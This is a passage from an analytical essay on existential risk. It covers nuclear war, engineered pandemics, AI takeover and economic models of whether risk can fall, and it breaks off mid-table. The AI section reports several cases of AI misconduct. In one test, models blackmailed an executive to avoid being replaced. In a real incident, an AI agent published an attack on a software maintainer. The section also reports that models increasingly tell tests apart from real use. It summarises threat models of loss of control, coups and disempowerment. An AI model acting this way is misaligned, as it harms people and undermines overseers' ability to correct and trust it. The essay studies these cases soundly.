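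The formal limits on the largest arsenals have since disappeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives these estimates for January 2026:

| Warheads | Number |
|---|---|
| All, including retired ones | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | 9,745 |
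| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen in most years since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising as dismantling slows. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the number of usable warheads has already increased by about 130 in a year.

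China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. A third arsenal large enough to end civilisation would raise E from 2 to 3. If P stayed the same for each leader, this would cut median survival by a third. It would also create two more pairs of rivals who could misread each other.

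Countries with smaller arsenals have fought each other too. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

Diplomacy has done little to replace the lost treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing New START's main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. In May 2026, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty became the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

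On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

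Some protection against mistakes remains. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia and the United States still carry out several measures they negotiated during the Cold War, including warning each other before certain missile launches. China has a launch-warning agreement with Russia but none with the United States.

All this supports the view that nuclear war is a serious danger, and probably a growing one. But the explosions would not reach most of the world's population, so the case that nuclear war could end humanity depends mainly on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail.

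The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces how a nuclear war could lead to famine. Explosions start fires, and the amount of soot depends on what burns. Rain and snow remove most of the soot fairly quickly if it stays low in the atmosphere, but it can remain for years if the heat lifts it into the stratosphere. Harvests then depend on how much the soot cools the climate, and the number of deaths depends on how governments, markets and farmers respond.

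Each step adds uncertainty. Modern cities may burn very differently from those bombed in the Second World War, and scientists know little about how rubble burns. The committee also found that many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000, about half the number now deployed. The committee did no modelling and left out radioactive fallout, so it offers no estimate of deaths. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that scientists disagree about how severe the climate effects would be.

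In one of the gloomier estimates, published in *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues calculated that the famine after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but about three billion people would survive. Even if 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, more than most estimates of the world's population in 1000 BC. Countries such as New Zealand and Australia would probably suffer much less than those that fought.

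The science academies of the G7 countries have warned that nuclear war could destroy entire ecosystems and cause "extinction of species", as Common Dreams reports. But their warning covers species in general, many of which live in only one small area. For humans, the evidence for a risk of global collapse is much stronger than the evidence for a risk of extinction. There is hardly any evidence about whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild.

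### Engineered pandemics

Unlike a bomb, a germ reproduces, so a small group could in principle do as much harm as a large state. This is why Sotos's E is so much higher for biotechnology. The equipment has also become cheaper. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using pieces of DNA ordered by mail.

The history of attacks is much less alarming than the history of the technology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo roof in 1993. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult did kill people with nerve gas. Growing a dangerous strain, keeping it alive and spreading it all require practical skills that people seldom learn from written instructions.

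The anthrax letters of 2001 are a more worrying case for Sotos's model. They killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory who worked on defences against anthrax. Ivins belonged to the kind of group that Sotos counts. However, anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and some scientists doubt the FBI's conclusion.

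States have gone much further. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it, and produced smallpox and anthrax in large quantities. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. No country admits to having such a programme today. A state has the skills that Aum lacked, but an uncontrollable germ would also kill its own people.

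To kill everybody, a disease would have to reach every isolated community and kill even people with natural resistance. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, but the rabbit population survived. Milder strains soon spread more successfully because their hosts lived longer, and the surviving rabbits bred resistant offspring.

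A fungal disease has probably wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians. It can live in water and in species it doesn't kill, so it can keep infecting a rare species until none are left. Most human diseases run out of people to infect long before that. Someone trying to cause human extinction would need a germ that avoids this limit, or several germs released in many places, and would have to get the design right without testing it on a large population.

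AI could supply some of the missing skill. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. They said it would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to take years, but an AI system had apparently done it by the time the study came out. Over twenty years, a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to 6 per cent, and one of 1.5 per cent to 26 per cent. The specialists thought strong safeguards on AI models and on companies that sell DNA could bring the yearly risk down to 0.4 per cent.

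Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant tasks. A tiny chance is still small when tripled, but AI might also increase the number of capable people. Sotos assumes in his model that there are 180,000 of them, which gives a median survival of 390 years. If there were ten million, it would fall to seven years.

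The forecasts are about an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed at least seventy times as many people and did not come close to ending civilisation. There is good evidence that a deliberate epidemic is becoming easier to cause, but very little evidence about how likely one would be to kill everyone.

### Artificial intelligence

AI could also cause a catastrophe without helping people to use other weapons. It could set off the runaway military escalation that Garrett fears, or people might hand over so much of the economy and government to AI that they could no longer take it back, even if no system had attacked them. Most high estimates of the risk are mainly based on the possibility that AI systems pursuing their own goals will take over.

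The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided this last route into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, with 2070 as the deadline:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
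| It is much harder to make such AI safe than to make unsafe AI that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Critics of this method say that people tend to give each step a moderate probability, which makes any long list multiply to a small number. Some also think a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps did not.

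AI has improved quickly since 2021, and companies are competing to build more capable agents, which makes the first two steps in the table more likely. If both were certain, Carlsmith's other figures would give an overall probability of about 10 per cent. If the fourth step were also certain, they would give 15 per cent. A much higher estimate would require evidence about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could regain control.

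In an artificial test in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of the email at an imaginary firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several rival models did so in about 80 per cent or more. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so these figures don't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The results still show that training had not reliably prevented such behaviour.

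Later in 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. In this case the AI was following orders from hackers who had misled it about the purpose of the work.

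An incident in February 2026 involved less human direction. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent looked into his background and published an article accusing him of prejudice. The harm was small, but it happened outside a test, and at first nobody could tell who was responsible for the agent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out the same month. It concluded that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant ones such as working without supervision. It also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of safety. The experts disagreed about how likely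 a loss of control was. The report's conclusions applied to the systems they could study at the end of 2025, and newer systems are considerably more capable.

These incidents and assessments are good evidence that developers can't fully predict or control what their systems do, but they provide much less evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND and two colleagues looked for ways AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. He described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team concluded that extinction is possible but extremely difficult to achieve, and that disease is a more plausible means than nuclear war.

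Human extinction is hard to cause partly because there are so many people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to repopulate the Earth. The RAND team thought that to cause extinction, an AI would need to aim at it, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help or hide its plans from them, and be able to keep running after everyone was dead.

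Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry. It could hunt down the last isolated communities over centuries, and people have committed genocide with very simple technology once they controlled a territory. This is a good answer to the argument from numbers, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control. The RAND team's analysis is most useful against fears of a sudden attack by AI that still depends on people, and has little bearing on Carlsmith's fifth step, the permanent loss of human power.

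### What the estimates say

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He said his figures for particular dangers could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median answer from each group.

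| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe | Experts, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's column covers more outcomes than the other two because it includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. This may explain part of the difference for AI, where many people fear a loss of control more than a quick death. It can't explain why the experts gave a higher figure for nuclear war than he did.

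The two groups in the tournament disagreed less about disasters short of extinction. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, and superforecasters gave 9 per cent. Their estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe and six for extinction. Much of their disagreement is about whether a very bad disaster would go on to kill almost everybody, and the evidence on nuclear war and disease is thinnest on that question.

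If the risk stayed at Ord's level, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about four centuries. At the experts' level, it would have an even chance of lasting nearly nine centuries, and at the superforecasters' level, about 54 centuries. How long humanity has to end the danger therefore depends heavily on whose estimate is right.

Later surveys haven't narrowed the range of estimates. In late 2023 Katja Grace, who also argued that our existence favours a late filter, worked with several colleagues to survey 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was about 14 per cent. Other researchers in the same survey were asked only about such outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower outcome can't be more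 likely than a broader one that includes it, so wording alone can double the median answer.

Ord reviewed his estimates in a 2024 talk called *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He described changes in both directions for AI, such as more interest from governments and fiercer competition between companies. He did not publish new figures.

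### Why informed people disagree

Many superforecasters started with how rarely events like extinction happen and wanted strong evidence before moving far from that rate. People who gave high estimates more often started with the argument that the past is a poor guide, because humanity has never shared the planet with anything more intelligent than itself. There is no long record of AI to settle the dispute, so forecasters' estimates depend largely on where they start.

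Several philosophers and AI researchers reviewed Carlsmith's paper and gave their own probabilities for the steps of his argument. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, arrived at more than 77 per cent, almost four million times the 0.00002 per cent given by Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts the time of perils.

Surveys of experts on existential risk may also overstate the risk, because someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to spend a career studying it. People who build AI have money and reputations at stake, so a survey of them might understate the risk.

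People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. It was less than one in ten million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events beside the question. Answering in percentages may lead people to choose a small round number, while odds shown with such examples may suggest that a tiny number is expected.

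Discussion hasn't removed the differences. Tournament participants argued in teams for months and could win money for persuasive reasoning, but few of them changed their minds much. The institute then brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, who spent weeks reading each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would show that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

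In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. People who had been more accurate were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so accuracy on these questions gives little guidance on whose extinction estimates to trust. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that assume slow progress in AI.

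Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction itself. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out, and time will do little to make that judgement more precise. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent over the experts' 6 per cent by a factor of only 1.05.

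## What could bring the risk down for good

If the present risk is near the higher estimates, humanity can last only if it soon falls enormously. A fall from 20 per cent a century to 0.01 per cent, a factor of 2,000, would let a civilisation survive for about a million years on average. People have suggested that greater wisdom or wealth, settlements in space, or advanced AI might achieve this. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that wisdom, wealth or space settlement will do so quickly enough, and he explicitly sets AI aside.

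### Wisdom and better institutions

Sagan warned that a civilisation that gained power without wisdom would surely destroy itself. Ord is more specific about how humanity could become wiser. He treats it as a single agent that is still young and thinks it could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it grows up. A group can have qualities its members lack, as when a pension fund plans decades ahead for people who would save nothing on their own.

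Thorstad complains that neither writer explains why wisdom should grow so quickly, or how it would reduce the risk by so much. He uses political unity as a test case. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm in a global catastrophe. If those citizens are 5 per cent of the world's people, a world government would count twenty times as many lives, and so have about twenty times as much reason to prevent the catastrophe. The factor would be about six for India or China, 24 for the United States and more than fifty for Russia, all far short of 2,000.

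He has similar doubts about patience. Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, and Wales has had a commissioner for this since 2016. But voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

Thorstad's figure of twenty measures how much more reason governments would have to act, and the risk may fall by a very different amount. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and a war between them is now hard to imagine. They became allies and tied their economies together, which removed most of the reasons for fighting. The risk fell this far without either government gaining thousands of times more reason to avoid war. A similar change among the nuclear powers could cut the risk of nuclear war by far more than twentyfold, though it would do less to reduce the risk from a small group with a deadly virus.

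Institutions can also make dangerous technology much safer without anyone becoming wiser. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding had fallen by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Investigators achieved much of this by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study humanity's extinction. For existential risks, institutions would have to learn from near-accidents and smaller disasters.

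### Wealth

A society might choose to be safer as it gets richer, even without becoming wiser. Some economists think that pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air, a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applied the idea to existential risk.

In his model, part of the population produces ordinary goods and the rest produces safety, such as better protection for laboratories or more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. Each group has scientists who improve its technology and workers who use it. The risk depends on the total output of both groups:

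h = k × Cᵃ ÷ Sᵇ

Here h is the hazard rate per year, C is total consumption, S is the total output of safety, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and b how strongly safety lowers it. If C and S both double, the risk is multiplied by 2 to the power a − b. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.3, the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk rises by about 7 per cent. A society that always put the same share of its effort into safety would therefore become steadily more dangerous as it grew.

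Aschenbrenner expects that share to rise, because as people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they would lose more by dying. In his model, each time consumption doubles, the value of a little more consumption falls by a factor of 2 to the power γ. If γ is greater than 1, well-being approaches a ceiling, and people eventually give up a lot of growth for a little more safety. Most economic estimates of γ are above 1. People in the model act this way even if they care little about the distant future, because they want to stay alive themselves.

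The risk therefore first rises and then falls. While people are poor, they put nearly all their effort into consumption. As they get richer, they move workers into safety, and later scientists too. When a is greater than b, the risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely if

γ > 1 and (a − b) ÷ b < R

R is the percentage by which output per person eventually grows for each 1 per cent of population growth. It is positive because more people means more researchers. Aschenbrenner cites estimates between 0.5 and 2. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, the left-hand side of the second condition is 0.33, which is low enough to meet the condition for any R in that range. If a is 0.5 instead, the left-hand side is 0.67, which is too high for the lowest estimate of R. With that estimate, catastrophe is eventually certain even if nearly everybody works on safety.

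When both conditions hold, the risk eventually falls at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person. If γ is 1.5 and consumption grows by 1 per cent a year, the risk halves about every 140 years.

Nobody has measured a or b. Aschenbrenner infers that a is larger than b because the risk seems to have risen over the past century even though safety efforts have grown, but he found no good data on those efforts. The model also relies on a growing population to supply researchers, whereas the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. Unless machines take over much of the research, progress in safety could slow before the risk has fallen far.

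In 2022 Thorstad called this probably the best argument for a time of perils, and he still ranks it among the best. He makes three objections:

- **Technology.** Most pessimists fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances, whether or not people consume more.
- **Dangerous defences.** Safety research can itself create risks. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks this misuse is the greater danger.
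- **Bad policy.** The model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. In reality, each country gains from safety measures that others pay for, so all of them are likely to spend too little.

One reply to the objection about technology is that knowledge harms nobody until someone builds something with it. This reply is fairly strong for nuclear weapons, which need large factories, but weaker for a virus that a small laboratory could make from a published design.

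### When technology itself is the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology raises the risk directly:

h = k × Aᵃ × xᵇ

A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products. The exponent a measures how much danger new technology adds, and b measures how well giving up consumption reduces that danger. The table shows what happens when technology doubles, using the simulation's values of a = 1, b = 2 and γ = 1.5.

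| What society does with the gain | Consumption | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consumes all of it | Doubles | Doubles |
| Gives up just enough to keep the risk steady | Rises by 41% | Unchanged |
| Makes the model's best choice in the long run | Rises by 32% | Falls by 13% |
| Gives up all of it | Unchanged | Halves |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is greater than a, so a society that stops increasing its consumption can always use new technology to become safer. Under this assumption, and with technology growing steadily, the best policy gives society a chance of surviving indefinitely exactly when γ is greater than 1. With the values in the table, technology must also eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time, so adding the same amount every year would not be enough.

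The simulation starts in about 1949 and assumes that today's risk is about 0.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent a century. The risk climbs to nearly 0.2 per cent a year by about 2050 and then declines, which gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself. If the risk were twice as high throughout, that chance would be 42 per cent.

If technology doubles every 35 years, the risk eventually halves only about every 170 years, so a thousandfold fall takes about 1,700 years. After ten doublings of technology on the long-run path, people sacrifice about 98 per cent of what they could consume. They are still sixteen times richer than at the start, but the risk has fallen only to a quarter of its initial level. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a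 great underestimate of spending on safety in their sense, which includes the cost of regulation, but actual spending is still far below the 98 per cent sacrificed on the long-run path.

They believe the new model answers Thorstad's criticism. It does answer his objection about technology, since in it new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. It doesn't answer his point about dangerous defences, because every sacrifice in the model reduces the risk. It also doesn't show that b is greater than a. Someone who fears an invention that would let any individual kill millions may think that no affordable amount of protection could offset it. If b is not greater than a, society can avoid catastrophe only by letting its consumption fall towards zero.

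The answer on bad policy is also incomplete. Safety rises in the model even if governments discount the future at an ordinary rate, so they don't have to be especially patient. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the benefits of growth could shrink or even reverse if policy is bad enough. Suppose governments valued human survival at a twenty-fifth of what it is worth to the world, as a country with 4 per cent of the world's people might. With the simulation's parameters, they would start to sacrifice consumption for safety more than a century later than if they valued it fully, when the risk had reached nearly 2 per cent a year. The risk would still fall after that, but humanity's chance of surviving would be only a few per cent.

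Rivalry could make policy worse still. A contributor to the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries, however rich, spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If so, wealth would do little to end an arms race unless the rivals also found a way to trust each other.

Another contributor to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asks what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk would stay the same, but the contributor expects it to fall nearly to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The contributor is thinking of transition risks, whereas the model treats all the danger as state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would have to go through the nuclear standoffs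 of the twentieth century again.

The effect of speed on transition risks depends on whether experiments are riskier when people do many at once. If society invents everything twice as fast but each invention carries the same risk, the yearly risk doubles but lasts half as long, so the total risk stays the same. If the yearly risk quadruples instead, the total doubles.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero, because existing technology makes stagnation dangerous, and could easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate may have an upper limit if risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Growth can therefore help end the danger, but only if defences or good policy come with it.

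### Settling space

Sagan thought that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", because a species on one planet can die in a single disaster. The astronomer Milan Ćirković also considers space settlement the only realistic hope for long-term survival.

The distance between planets gives excellent protection against natural disasters, because an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in 10,000 for all natural disasters and one in 1,000 for climate change, compared with one in six for all dangers combined. Removing both would reduce his total by less than a hundredth.

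Settlements would also help against a nuclear war confined to the Earth, or a germ that escaped from a laboratory. A journey to Mars takes more than six months, so most deadly diseases would become apparent on the way. Settlers would live in sealed buildings and could turn visitors away. They would be less safe from someone who deliberately sent them a slow-acting disease. Thorstad also doubts, as Garrett's critics did, that a settlement on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine.

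The number of settlements matters less than whether one disaster can reach them all. If five settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five would be about one in 3,000. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that a hostile AI would destroy every settlement, the risk of losing them all could not fall below 5 per cent, however many settlements people built.

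A settlement protects humanity only if it can survive without help from Earth. It would need to make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts, and its people would have to bear healthy children in low gravity, which nobody has tried. When eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona, for two years from 1991, the oxygen fell from 21 per cent to about 14 per cent and the managers had to pump in more. Elon Musk has talked of a million people living on Mars by about 2050, but Garrett's estimate of many decades and possibly centuries seems more realistic.

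Settlements around other stars would be safer because they would be so far away. The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years away, so people there would have about 38 years' warning of a weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, but less than six months' warning of one travelling at nine-tenths. Thorstad expects settlement of other stars to take many millennia. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, most civilisations would die out long before settlement gave them much protection, whereas at 1 per cent most would survive the first few millennia. Space settlement is therefore a much better plan for people who think the present risk is fairly low.

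Space settlement could also create new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that it would make catastrophic wars more likely. Settlers would be able to move asteroids, and governments separated by millions of kilometres might find it hard to trust each other or check what weapons the others had.

### Advanced AI

AI differs from the other remedies because it could arrive soon and help against nearly every danger. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that it might put civilisation under a single authority capable of managing existential risks. Shulman gives a more detailed list of what advanced technology, including AI, could do:

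- Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases.
- Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter.
- Local factories could replace long supply chains, so that industry could regrow after a disaster.
- Trustworthy AI could stop hostile AI.
- AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman thinks the world will keep changing until it reaches a stable condition. AI could make such a condition last much longer than any human government. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its original goals, correct any copying errors, and check its later decisions against them. Its officials would not grow old or be replaced by successors with different ideas. If no rival were strong enough to overthrow it, it could last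 for millions of years.

If the first superintelligent AI is trustworthy, it may protect people from later ones that are not, since it would have a head start. Much of the danger from AI might then be over within a few decades.

Shulman adds that nobody needs to be certain of reaching this condition. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk will always be 20 per cent a century or always 0.01 per cent. The chance of surviving a thousand centuries is then about 45 per cent, because humanity would very probably survive that long at the lower rate. Averaging the two rates to about 10 per cent would wrongly make survival look practically impossible. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a constant high risk as the only serious possibility, but optimists still have to show why a lasting low risk deserves anything like a 50 per cent chance.

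In a separate 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers, for example, now need about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Another is that a single slow step, such as building factories or running physical experiments, can stall progress.

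These difficulties could delay a solution without preventing one. AI doesn't need to improve explosively to monitor laboratories or help inspectors check a treaty, and it has continued to improve quickly since Thorstad wrote. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, a delay of a hundred years would reduce humanity's chance of surviving by a fifth, which is serious but not hopeless. His doubts count more against the strongest claims, such as the claim that AI police could keep the peace for billions of years.

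Rapid progress would also cause problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as Amodei expects, people can't leave all the resulting problems for a trustworthy superintelligence to solve later. New weapons might appear before one exists, and early decisions about who controls AI or owns resources in space might be hard to reverse.

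Rival governments would also have to trust any AI that enforced their agreements. Each would want proof that its rivals had not trained the AI to favour themselves. Inspectors can't yet determine a large AI model's goals from its billions of internal numbers, and tests of its behaviour are not a reliable substitute.

Even a reliable enforcer might protect a terrible order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a few people could use AI to seize power, because they would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power more slowly, without a coup. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human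 interests, even if every machine followed its instructions.

Because such an order could be permanent, using AI to end the danger replaces a risk that recurs every century with a one-time risk. Suppose a lasting AI-enforced peace, set up now, would have a 20 per cent chance of turning into permanent tyranny, and another century of preparation would halve that chance. If the other risks are 1 per cent a century, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 89 per cent. If they are 20 per cent a century, waiting lowers it to 72 per cent. People therefore have more reason to accept a solution before they know it is safe if they think the world is already very dangerous.

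## What follows for work on existential risk

Ord and Thorstad found that greater danger to humanity often doesn't make reducing that danger more important, because the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. The four views imply very different lengths of time.

### The simple model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a model that Ord devised. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so its future is worth

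v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries like ours if existential risk is 20 per cent a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's value and a chance of all the later ones, which together are worth v ÷ r. The value of the cut is therefore

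f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of a given percentage cut in risk does not depend on how high the risk is. A 10 per cent cut is worth a tenth of a century whether r is 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future humanity can expect afterwards is shorter.

Pessimism looks even less helpful if we measure reductions in percentage points instead of as fractions of the risk. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent. But getting from 20 to 19 per cent is probably much easier than getting from 2 to 1, so fractions are the fairer comparison.

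The cut is worth more if later centuries are better than ours, for example because more people live in them. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10 per cent cut for several patterns of growth:

| Value of each later century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5v | about 50,000v |
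| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

If people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, value would grow roughly with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that they would keep this up for long. In any case, growth strengthens the case for reducing existential risk far more on optimists' estimates of that risk than on pessimists', because at a risk of 20 per cent a century humanity would be unlikely to reach the most valuable centuries.

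Making the cut in risk permanent doesn't help pessimists much either. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, reducing each of those risks by a tenth is worth 0.56v, and even a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth only 45v. If the danger is high and never ends, preventing extinction is worth about as much as the lives of the next few generations. That is still a great deal, but less than the astronomical value many philosophers have claimed.

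### If the danger is temporary

The value is much greater if humanity has to survive only N dangerous centuries before the risk falls to a lower level, q. A future at that level is worth S = v(1 − q) ÷ q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous period and can't exceed f × v. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century (f × r), multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. Thorstad's table shows what a 10 per cent cut is worth when r is 20 per cent:

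| Post-peril risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
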